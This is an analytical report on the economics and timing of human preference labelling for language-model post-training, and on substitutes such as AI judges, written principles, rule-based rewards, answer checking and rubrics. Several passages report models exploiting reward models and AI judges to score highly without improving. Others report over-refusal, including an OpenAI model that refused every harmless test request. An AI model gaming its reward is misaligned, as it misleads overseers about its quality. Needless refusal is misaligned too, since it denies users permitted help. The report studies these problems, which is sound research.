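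Prices vary partly because they are quoted for different units. Someone who pays $10 to have nine responses ranked gets 36 overlapping pairs, at about 28 cents each. Most of the remaining variation probably comes from differences in the work. Bansal, Dang and Grover paid crowd workers on Mechanical Turk to judge short texts, as did Bansal and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues used a list price for about 300 words. A commercial developer is more likely to want longer conversations, better-paid annotators and a vendor to manage them.

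### What specialists charge

Developers were already moving towards specialist labellers by 2024. *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024), a Fortune report, quotes an AI start-up founder who says his field had gone from needing "middle-school-level data" to needing experts within a couple of years. Another company, which was building an AI trainer for dementia caregivers, said its labelling costs had risen 40% in a year because it needed gerontologists and experienced caregivers.

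In autumn 2026, Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offered $50–60 an hour to people with either a bachelor's degree and two or three years' experience or a master's degree recently finished or under way. Mercor does not count these people as specialists, but the pay is four to five times the crowd rate in *SHARD*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October.

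The highest rates are not typical. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compared the median rates that platforms advertised to US residents on 4 December 2026. For law, medicine and finance, these ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. For the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst. This range suggests that "expert" covers very different people and tasks. Advertised rates also don't show how many hours of work a recruit will get.

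At $400 an hour, $10 buys 90 seconds of a lawyer's time, so Lambert's prices for preference labels can hardly include much work at that rate. It also wouldn't make sense for a developer to have such a lawyer pick the better answer in thousands of pairs. If the lawyer instead spends three hours writing a rubric, for $1,200, and an AI judge uses it to score 10,000 responses, the lawyer's work costs 12 cents per response. We would expect this kind of arrangement if the scarcity view is right.

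### What disagreement costs

A wrong label may be poor value however little it costs, and annotators often disagree. The screened annotators who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report that a second group, which OpenAI hired through the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to have increased agreement.

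Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a lower figure of about 63%, but this is agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers. Anthropic selected the workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. Agreement also depends on the type of judgement. In *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, student annotators agreed 70% of the time about which response was more helpful and 86% about which was more harmless.

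A simple model turns agreement into accuracy. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each annotator finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution above one half is p ≈ 0.84, so each annotator is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

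p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

Paying three people therefore cuts the error rate from 16% to 7% but raises the cost of a label from $5 to $15. The developer can get the same result for less by asking the third person only when the first two disagree. That happens for 27% of pairs, so the average cost is $11.35.

The model fits real data fairly well. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, reports that single annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators did so 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. From the 72% and 73% figures, the model predicts 78% for the majority. But this test can't detect mistakes that annotators and researchers share. The model also assumes that a right answer exists, and if two people simply like different poems, hiring a third won't make the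 label more accurate.

When training a reward model, a developer usually learns more by spending $15 on single labels for three different pairs than on a majority verdict for one pair. Under the same assumptions, the three single labels carry about 1.1 bits of information and the majority verdict carries about 0.64. Paying for several opinions makes more sense for a test set, because an error there can make a worse model look better.

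Repeating an AI judgement is much cheaper than repeating a human one, but it may not make the label more accurate. Lee and colleagues had their AI judge reason through each pair sixteen separate times and averaged the verdicts. This cost sixteen times as much as a single verdict, yet agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. To get varied reasoning, they had to make the model's output more random, which may have made the reasoning worse.

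### The falling price of AI judging

The AI prices above are already out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise research by Epoch AI, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. The cost of scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science fell from about $0.30 per question in early 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

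Measuring cost at a fixed benchmark score makes sense for AI judging, because a judge that was good enough to compare two summaries in 2023 is still good enough for that job. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The decline in the cost of reaching a given score also slows over time, from 75-fold per year when a model first reaches that score to 4.7-fold per year two years later.

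The reported cost of AI preference labels in research has also fallen. Bansal, Dang and Grover paid 1.3 cents per comparison in 2023, and the 2024 paper reports 0.2 cents. Both used a GPT-3.5 Turbo model, but the prompts and texts were different, which may explain part of the drop.

The cost of AI labels may fall more slowly for harder judgements. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that models trained with more reinforcement learning solve harder tasks partly by producing much longer outputs, which the user pays for every time. An AI judge that has to read a large program, run it and reason about the result will cost far more than one that picks the better of two summaries.

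If a human label costs $5, cutting the price of an AI label from 6 cents to a twentieth of a cent hardly matters to a developer choosing between them, because it raises the saving from $4.94 to just under $5. The lower price matters more for jobs that nobody would give to people, such as scoring every response during reinforcement learning. Ten million scores would cost $50 million from people at $5 each, $600,000 from an AI at 6 cents each, and $5,000 from an AI at a twentieth of a cent each.

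### How many labels repay the cost of an AI judge

A developer has to build the AI judge and check it before relying on it. Call this fixed cost F, and let c_h and c_a be the human and AI prices per label. Buying n labels costs n × c_h from people and F + n × c_a from the judge. The two are equal when

n = F / (c_h − c_a)

If F is $200,000, a human label costs $5 and an AI label costs 1 cent, then n is about 40,000, and the AI judge is cheaper only above that number of labels. These inputs are illustrative, and the table shows how n changes with the label prices while F stays at $200,000.

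| Case | Human price | AI price | Break-even number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $5 | $0.01 | 40,000 |
| AI price falls a hundredfold | $5 | $0.0001 | 40,000 |
| Three annotators judge every pair | $15 | $0.01 | 13,000 |
| Prices from Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $0.06 | 328,000 |
| Prices from Bansal and colleagues | $0.36 | $0.002 | 559,000 |

Once AI labels are much cheaper than human labels, their exact price has almost no effect on the comparison. The comparison depends almost entirely on the human price and the fixed cost, and the fixed cost itself depends on the human price because checking an AI judge takes human labels. Lee and colleagues used between 3,000 and 4,000 existing human labels per task to measure how well their AI judge matched people. A developer that bought 4,000 labels at $5 each for each of ten kinds of task would spend the whole $200,000 on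 checking.

An AI judge may not pay off any sooner for expensive expert labels than for cheaper ones if experts also have to check the judge. With F fixed at $200,000 and a human price of $100 per label, the break-even point is only about 2,000 labels. But if experts do the same 40,000 checks, the checking costs $4 million and the break-even point goes back to 40,000 labels. The developer can lower it by checking the judge with fewer labels or by using suitable labels it already owns.

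The formula also leaves out the start-up cost of human labelling. If hiring and instructing a team costs about as much as the wages during the first two months of *BeaverTails*, it roughly offsets an F of $200,000, and the AI judge is cheaper almost from the first label. A developer that already has an experienced team does not face this cost. The formula also treats human and AI labels as equally good, but whether they are depends on the task.

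Large developers buy enough ordinary labels that the AI judge is cheaper even if they must spend the full $200,000 to check it again for every new version of their model. Meta collected its 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages, by Lambert's count. That averages about 100,000 per stage, two and a half times the break-even number in the starting example.

The price of labels explains why a frontier developer that spends millions on post-training would automate, but not how carefully it would do so. Replacing 100,000 human labels at $5 each saves about $299,000 with a fully checked AI judge and about $499,000 with an unchecked one. The extra $200,000 is small for such a developer, so if it skips the checks, it is more likely trying to save time than money.

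## How long human feedback takes and why the delay matters

Human labels arrive weeks after a developer decides to buy them, and a first order can easily take two months or more. Much of that time passes before labelers start comparing responses.

### A purchase from start to finish

Lambert describes buying human feedback from the developer's side. The developer first has to find a data vendor that will take the order, which can be slow for a company the vendors don't know. The two sides then negotiate a contract, and the standard terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the results openly, which is awkward for a developer that publishes its models. Lambert also describes vendors repeatedly failing to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

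Next they agree on the instructions, which are long and cover many corner cases. For instance, the developer has to decide whether a curt but correct answer is better than a friendly one with a small mistake. Otherwise, annotators will decide for themselves and judge such cases differently.

The buyer also needs a place in the vendor's schedule. Demand for mathematics and coding work is so high that developers have to book it weeks ahead. Lambert says vendors plan who will work on what weeks or months in advance, much as AI labs allocate their computing clusters. A developer therefore can't always postpone an order when its plans change. If it has booked forty programmers for March and learns in February that its new model needs another month, the vendor may already have promised those programmers to another customer for April. The developer can then either collect labels on the old model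 in March or wait until the vendor has programmers available again.

In Lambert's $500,000 contract, the vendor delivers a batch every week for six weeks, with more labels in the later batches. In the first weeks, the developer reviews the labels to find and correct annotators' misunderstandings of the instructions, so it discards more of the early batches. By week four or five, it hopes to see the labels improving its model.

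This only works if the developer has its training code, its tests and its plans for the labels ready before the first batch arrives. Otherwise it can't tell the vendor what to change while there is still time. Lambert describes how this goes wrong for a team buying human preference data for the first time. The model doesn't improve, and in the last weeks of the contract the team has to keep collecting labels on responses from a model it no longer has confidence in.

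### How much of the delay is reading time

Judging one million pairs of responses at five minutes each takes 83,333 hours. That is one 40-hour week of work for about 2,080 people, or six weeks for about 350.

The $500,000 contract is much smaller. At $5 per label it would buy 100,000 labels, which take 8,333 hours to produce. A team of 35 working full time could finish them in six weeks, and a team of 200 could finish in just over one. An order of this size therefore takes six weeks mainly because the vendor has to find suitable people, the annotators have to learn the task, and the developer wants to see whether one batch helps before it commits to the next, and less because of reading time.

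A rough formula separates these delays:

weeks = s + N × t / (m × H)

An order for human feedback takes s + Nt/(mH) weeks, where s is the number of weeks spent on set-up, N is the number of labels, t is the hours each label takes, m is the number of annotators and H is the hours each of them works per week. Suppose set-up takes three weeks and 35 annotators need another six to do the labelling, for a total of nine. With 140 annotators, the total falls to four and a half weeks. Hiring more annotators can't bring it below three weeks, because it doesn't shorten set-up.

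Labeling teams also take time to grow. *Llama 2* reports the sizes of the 14 weekly batches of labels Meta collected for its chat model, and the effort started slowly. The last column assumes five minutes per comparison, which is an illustrative figure, not Meta's.

| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Full-time annotators needed at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 12 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 75 |
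| 7 | 84,388 | 176 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 285 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 520 |

Meta had collected 14% of its eventual 1.4 million comparisons after six weeks, and it collected 55% in the last four weeks. It attributes the growth to the annotators it added and the practice they were getting.

Unpaid judges are no quicker. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two AI models a question and vote for the better answer. It received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day around the start of 2024, with spikes when new models appeared, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). At that rate, collecting a million votes would take 500 to 1,000 days.

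An AI judge may not be fast at any single comparison, but a developer can run many copies at once. If each comparison takes ten seconds, one copy would need 116 days to make a million comparisons, while a thousand copies would finish in under three hours. People can work in parallel too, but at five minutes per comparison, a developer would need 30,000 annotators to finish in the same time. They would all have to be already trained and willing to take a job that lasts one morning.

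The AI judge also takes time to set up, because someone has to check it against human labels. Collecting 4,000 labels for one kind of task would take eight people a week. But the developer does this once for each judge and task, not for every batch.

### When the model changes during collection

A developer waiting for labels can stop changing its model so that the labels still apply when they arrive, but it then loses weeks in which it could have improved the model. If it keeps training the model, the labels may describe mistakes the model no longer makes. Nie and colleagues saw a reward model go out of date within about a month, which is shorter than Lambert's six-week contract.

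Shorter rounds make this choice easier. If a developer gathers labels evenly over six weeks and trains on them only at the end, the labels are three weeks old on average when training starts. If it trains on each weekly batch as it comes in and gives annotators the updated model, the average age drops to a few days.

While preparing *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic spent about five weeks collecting feedback on models that it updated roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talking to these models produced 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness, or about 4,400 a week. Anthropic already had 96,000 from earlier models.

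The first test between the resulting models was not quite fair, because the one with fresh labels had about 20% more data and better training settings. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only responses from the earliest model. The other was split evenly among responses from the earliest model, the weekly models, and an intermediate set-up that wrote several responses, usually 16, and showed annotators those that an early reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

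This is good evidence that 44,000 labels from a sequence of improving models are more useful than 44,000 from the first one. It is weaker evidence for weekly updates in particular, because only a third of the mixture came from those updates. According to the paper, its crowdworkers also probably got better during the project, which would have improved the later labels.

Meta's 14 weekly batches fed five successive versions of its chat model. If it spaced the versions evenly, Meta trained a new one about every three weeks, so it collected labels more often than it replaced the model. For the later Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of post-training, each with new preference labels. Meta trained the reward model on every label it had, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on preference labels without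 a reward model.

Labels also take longer to produce as the model improves. The average conversation in Meta's batches grew from 547 tokens to 1,008, partly because the company asked for longer exchanges. Annotators may therefore have had nearly twice as much to read for each label, and they increasingly found the two responses about equally good. Anthropic saw something similar. Its final reward model predicted 74% of choices between responses from the earliest model, but 67% of choices between responses from the weekly models.

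Delay also affected Anthropic's research methods. The company wanted to know when, during reinforcement learning, a model begins to exploit its reward model, raising its score without getting better. The rigorous way to find out is to have people compare snapshots of the model from different stages of training. Anthropic did some of this, but new comparisons "can be slow and expensive", so it also devised a quicker test that needed none but gave weaker evidence. It split its existing labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained the language model against one of them and used the other as a check. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. The paper calls these experiments inconclusive, because both reward models might share a flaw that a person would notice.

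### When the developer changes its rules

A change in the model makes old labels less informative. A change in the developer's rules can make them wrong.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe this problem at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wanted to retrain chat models periodically to follow updated rules on which requests to refuse and how. In one experiment, they used a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, and the resulting chat model refused too many harmless requests. Adding rewards from an AI judge that checked responses against the current written rules reduced these refusals by about ten percentage points.

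Sometimes the rules were fine, but the annotators had not been given them in enough detail. For example, when ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some of OpenAI's annotators favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting such mistakes often means relabelling the old data or collecting new data.

A more expensive mistake came to light only after OpenAI had finished training a model:

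1. The team asked annotators to produce four varied responses to each prompt and rate them. For a harmless prompt, one of the poor responses ought to be an unnecessary refusal, so that the reward model learns to mark refusals down.
2. The instructions asked for variety but didn't say how often to include a refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a badly rated example.
3. The reward model therefore saw three times as many refusals with good ratings as with bad ones.
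4. OpenAI ran reinforcement learning against this reward model, and the finished model refused every harmless request in the test set.

The safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The annotators had been doing similar work under similar instructions for several months, but their experience did not make up for an omission in the instructions. The team avoided a new round of labelling by inserting refusals by hand, from a list of about 50, into the data for harmless prompts, but it still had to train again.

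Mu and colleagues say that an AI judge needs careful instructions too, and that they had to revise theirs several times. But a correction to the judge's prompt applies to all the data at once, whereas new instructions to annotators don't change the labels they have already made. The researchers labelled 518 responses themselves to tune their judge, while the human-labelled alternative used ratings of four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. OpenAI is arguing for its own method in this paper and gives no timings for either approach, so the paper shows that relabelling takes more work but not how many weeks an AI judge saves.

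Anthropic's 2022 assistant was evasive partly because of a flaw in its feedback data that editing could not fix. When crowdworkers were trying to provoke the model, the company asked them to pick the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. This was a good way to explore bad behaviour, but beyond the first exchange, the labels contained no examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Anthropic partly compensated by training on more prompts about helpfulness, and said it hoped to collect a new dataset in which people chose the best response. Eight months later, in *Constitutional AI*, it reported using an AI to judge harmlessness.

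### How the wait compares with the time between releases

A six-week delay mattered less when new models were rare. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, and had reached GPT-5.6 by July 2026. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed nearly two months later. That makes seven new versions after GPT-5 in about thirteen months, or one every eight weeks on average.

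Anthropic has updated Claude Fable, its most capable generally available line, at a similar pace. It released Fable 5 on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Releasebot, *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes*, 2026, a copy of the company's notices). Google's faster and cheaper Flash line went from Gemini 3.5 on 19 May (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026) to Gemini 3.6 on 21 July (Tech Dev Notes, *Gemini Docs*, 2026, which tracks Google's documentation).

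| From | To | Interval | Share taken up by six weeks of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | about 3 months | about half |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | about 1 month | more than all of it |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | nearly 2 months | about three quarters |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 12 weeks | half |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | just under 10 weeks | about 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 weeks | two thirds |

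The gaps between releases are even shorter across all of a company's models. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 only twelve days before Fable 5. Releases from rival companies come closer together still. *AI Model Tracker* (2026) lists new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 17 February and 5 March 2026, a span of sixteen days.

The table makes human labelling look less practical than it is, because making a model can take longer than the interval between releases. A developer works on several models at once and can start collecting labels for the next one before releasing the current one. OpenAI's forum post *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* lists a training data cutoff of 30 April 2026, which was about four months before the model's release. A six-week labelling order would fit into those four months, with some time for set-up beforehand and training afterwards.

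A six-week labeling order would probably not fit into the schedule twice, so the delay does the most harm when the work has to be redone. A developer that discovers a gap in its instructions at the end of the order, as OpenAI did at the end of a training run, must either postpone the release or go ahead with the labels it has. Weekly batches would have given it several chances to notice the gap sooner. With an AI judge that finishes overnight, it could change the instructions, relabel everything and check the result dozens of times before the same deadline. Some of those attempts would be wasted, but a team that can try again the next day doesn't need to get its instructions right in advance.

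Companies sometimes delay part of a release to allow more safety testing. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it released three sizes but held back a fourth, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had time for enough red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful responses.

### What developers can do in the meantime

Developers can collect feedback while they do other work. Meta gathered new comparisons while it improved the model, and Anthropic used labels it already had for most of the experiments in its 2022 paper while the weekly collection was under way.

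A developer that buys labels continuously also goes through most of the set-up only once. After that, its contract is in place, its annotators know the task, and it never waits more than about a week for the next batch. The two-month wait mainly affects newcomers and established developers entering a field where they have no annotators yet. For a frontier developer with a standing team, using AI judges for routine labelling saves closer to a week. Better management can make human labelling much faster, but it can't reduce the time to a few hours.

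Some human work stays useful as the model changes. Lambert notes that buying demonstrations, which are ideal answers written by people, is less urgent than buying preference labels. Developers use demonstrations at the start of post-training, on a model that has only learned to predict text, so the answers don't need to resemble the latest version's responses. Prompts stay useful even longer because they contain no response. A developer can buy difficult legal questions in January and use them in April on a model that didn't exist when the lawyers wrote them.

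Demonstrations and prompts can also stop being useful. An example refusal written under last year's rules is as obsolete as a preference label from the same month. A prompt stops being useful once the model answers it well every time, which is one reason to keep asking annotators for harder ones. Meta had its annotators start with simple prompts and move to complex ones as Llama 2 improved.

Still, a developer can order this kind of work well ahead and store it, but it can't collect comparisons of the latest model's responses until that model exists. Delay is therefore a reason to automate the comparisons, but not to stop using people altogether. Lambert reports that, apart from preference labels, developers now use human data mainly for prompts and for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

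## How AI judges, written rules and automatic checks replace human labels

Some substitutes for human comparisons use a language model that follows written instructions, and others use a program that checks an answer against a known one. All of them still need people, though usually fewer and at a different stage.

### Written principles and self-criticism

For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic started with an assistant trained with RLHF on human labels for helpfulness alone. It would help with almost anything, and they used it to make the training data for a more careful assistant.

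In the first stage, the helpful assistant answers a prompt meant to draw out something harmful. For instance, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. Anthropic then instructs the assistant to identify what is harmful about its answer, and it writes that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer without the harmful parts, it advises against breaking in. Anthropic wrote sixteen principles for critiquing and rewriting answers, and drew one at random for each revision.

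Four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts produced about 730,000 rewritten answers. Anthropic trained a fresh model to imitate them, and included ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. Bai and colleagues found that the model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. Skipping the criticism made almost no difference with large models.

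The second stage is RLHF with a model in place of the annotator. The new model writes two responses to a harmful prompt, and a separate model judges them against a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. Anthropic takes the probabilities this judge gives to "A" and "B" as the next piece of text and rescales them to add up to one. If the original probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15, the label records a 75% chance that A is better, whereas an annotator would simply have picked A.

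These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.75 moves the gap between the two scores towards ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, while an all-or-nothing label keeps widening it. This became a problem when Anthropic had the judge reason in writing before choosing, because the judge usually settled on one answer as it reasoned, and its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Anthropic fixed this by limiting those labels to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the target gap to about 0.4 at most.

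Even so, too much training made the model overly harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to improve the responses.

Constitutional AI removed all human harmlessness labels from training, but it still needed a lot of human work. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied 43% of the comparisons. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, while a model generated the rest, and they made another 18,409 comparisons to test the trained models.

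### Policies split into yes-or-no questions

An instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the AI judge to decide what counts as harm. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI thought a commercial product needed more detailed rules. They also observed that language models are more accurate at answering narrow questions, such as whether a response contains an apology, than at rating a response against a long policy.

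Rule-based rewards break the policy into propositions that are either true or false of a response: it apologises, it refuses, it is judgemental towards the user, it complies with at least part of the request. Under the policy, the model should refuse some requests outright, decline others gently (such as a request for methods of self-harm) and fulfil the rest. Whether a response should refuse therefore depends on the type of request, but it should never be judgemental.

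During reinforcement learning, a grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. OpenAI adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model:

R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here R_rm is the score from a reward model trained on people's choices about helpfulness, each φ is a probability based on the grader's answers, and each w is a weight.

Suppose someone asks how to burgle a house (the numbers here are invented). The reward model measures only helpfulness, so it gives full instructions a score of 2.0 and any refusal 0.5. The rules then add 1 for refusing, subtract 3 for disallowed content and subtract 0.8 for being judgemental. If the grader gives each of these features a probability of either 0 or 1, the total is −1.0 for the instructions, 1.5 for a polite refusal and 0.7 for a judgemental refusal.

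OpenAI did not set its weights by hand. A model wrote four responses to each prompt, one ideal and the others flawed in specified ways, so the team already knew the right order. A simple fitting procedure then adjusted the weights to reduce this penalty:

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The penalty is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. In the example, the polite refusal leads the judgemental one by only 0.8, so the penalty is 0.2 and the weights would still change slightly. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

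Grading the propositions requires a much more capable model. Average accuracy was 44% for OpenAI's smallest grader and 94% for its largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4.

Researchers on the team compared the finished models without knowing which was which. For each model, the table gives the percentage of responses free of disallowed content and the percentage of harmless requests the model didn't refuse.

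| Safety training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

OpenAI's main result is in the last column, a kind of average (the harmonic mean) that treats unsafe answers and needless refusals as equally bad. By that measure, a model with no safety data beats the one trained on human safety labels. A developer that worried much more about dangerous answers than about annoyed users could reasonably prefer the human labels. But the rules achieved a better balance and needed only 518 hand-labelled responses. When the team cut the human safety data to the same number, the model did somewhat worse on both unsafe answers and needless refusals.

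Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, because the propositions that make an essay good are hard to list. They suggest using rules for faults that are easy to name, such as slang, and human preference labels for qualities such as coherence. People still have to agree on the policy first.

### Tests and known answers

A mathematics problem with a known answer doesn't need a judge. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used this fact on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two reasoning models. It trained the first, R1-Zero, with no human demonstrations, preference labels or reward model. The training worked as follows:

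1. The model writes sixteen responses to the same problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives it a 1 or a 0. For programming problems, it runs the code against a set of tests. A second check rewards the model for laying out its reasoning and its answer in the required format.
3. The training algorithm compares each response with the rest of its group, using the formula A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the response's reward.
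4. Responses with a positive A become more likely, and those with a negative A less likely.

If four of the sixteen answers are right and all sixteen have the correct format, the mean of the correctness scores is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all sixteen answers are right, or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem. A developer therefore needs problems that its model solves only some of the time.

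R1-Zero trained on 512 responses per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses. People would have needed about 440,000 hours to judge them at five minutes each, or more than 200 years of full-time work for one person. Many were far too long to read in five minutes. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This result relied on a great deal of human work, but most of it was not done for DeepSeek. The problems it used included exam questions, programming contest problems and real software bugs from the website GitHub that programmers had written tests for. The official tests for 7,655 contest problems were not public, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated new ones. It then checked the new tests against contestants' past submissions, discarding tests that failed correct programs and keeping those that caught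 faulty ones.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit them during long training runs. Checking answers against known ones is harder to exploit, but it can still reward guessing. DeepSeek's training set included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, and a model that guesses among four options earns the full reward a quarter of the time. The company left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. A program can check a proof only if it is written in a formal language. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests were slow enough to hold up training.

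Most writing and conversation has no correct answer to check against. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To train the second model, R1, DeepSeek brought annotators back. They rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model imitated their examples to produce more, and people checked the results.

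DeepSeek used an AI judge to label 66,000 pairs of responses for helpfulness. The judge compared each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average preference. It trained a reward model on these labels. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model being trained to exploit them.

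R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in this final stage, while its AIME score barely changed. But ArenaHard also uses an AI judge, and DeepSeek had written the instructions for its own judge in ArenaHard's format. Some of the gain may come from R1 learning to write answers that AI judges score highly.

### Rubrics for work without a known answer

A rubric breaks the judgement of an open-ended response into smaller ones that an AI judge can make more reliably. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at the data vendor Scale AI. They gave each prompt its own list of criteria and computed the reward as

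r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is the criterion's weight. A known answer is then a rubric with one criterion.

Suppose a tenant wants a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit, and a lawyer writes the rubric below. The criteria and the two letters are invented, but the weights are the ones Gunjal and colleagues gave their four categories.

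| Criterion | Category | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the legal deadline for returning the deposit | Essential | 1.0 | no | yes |
| States the amount owed | Essential | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Mentions the signed inspection report | Important | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Fits on one page | Optional | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| Avoids threatening criminal charges | Pitfall | 0.9 | yes | no |
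| **Score** | | **3.9 in total** | **2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74** | **2.3 / 3.9 = 0.59** |

Training would favour letter A, even though it leaves out the deadline. Under the instructions Gunjal and colleagues gave for writing rubrics, omitting an essential item invalidates a response, but a weighted sum lets smaller merits make up for the omission. In their second method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10 without fixed weights, so it can give the letter a low score for the missing deadline, whatever its other merits. This method did better overall, though it is harder to see how the judge reached a score.

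Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of scoring answers on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which clinicians had written about 48,000 criteria. They trained a small model on 3,500 of the prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
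| A rubric that clinicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The clinicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a good answer. An expert may therefore be able to write one good answer and leave the criteria to a model, and in some fields a stronger model could write the answer too. Scale AI sells expert work, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. The paper's emphasis on expert guidance suits the company better, but the gap between 32.0% and 35.9% supports it. The claim that even the weakest rubrics clearly beat a reference answer has much less support, since the difference is 0.3 points.

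GPT-4o mini, a small model, scored the responses both during training and in the paper's main tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to produce responses that GPT-4o mini tends to score highly, although the test criteria came from clinicians.

A rubric may get less reuse than the usual description suggests, in which experts write the criteria once and an AI judge applies them many times. Gunjal and colleagues had their model write sixteen responses to each prompt on each pass through the data, and each prompt had its own rubric. A fixed list of general criteria did worse because it missed what mattered for each prompt. They used about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, and had language models write the rubrics. If an expert took half an hour per rubric, the medical set alone would take 10,000 hours. Lambert reports that developers often start with a general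 rubric for a whole field and have a model fill in the details for each prompt.

Existing preference labels can also help produce rubrics. In *C2* (2026), a model proposes rubrics for pairs of responses that already have a label. A rubric counts as helpful if it moves the model's judgement towards the labelled choice, and as misleading if it moves it away. Training on these examples teaches one model to write better rubrics and another to ignore bad ones. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a second model checks whether each rubric picks out the preferred response, and 87% pass at the first attempt. That figure may overstate the rubrics' quality, because the checking model is told which response is preferred. Both methods get more use out of existing human labels but still need them.

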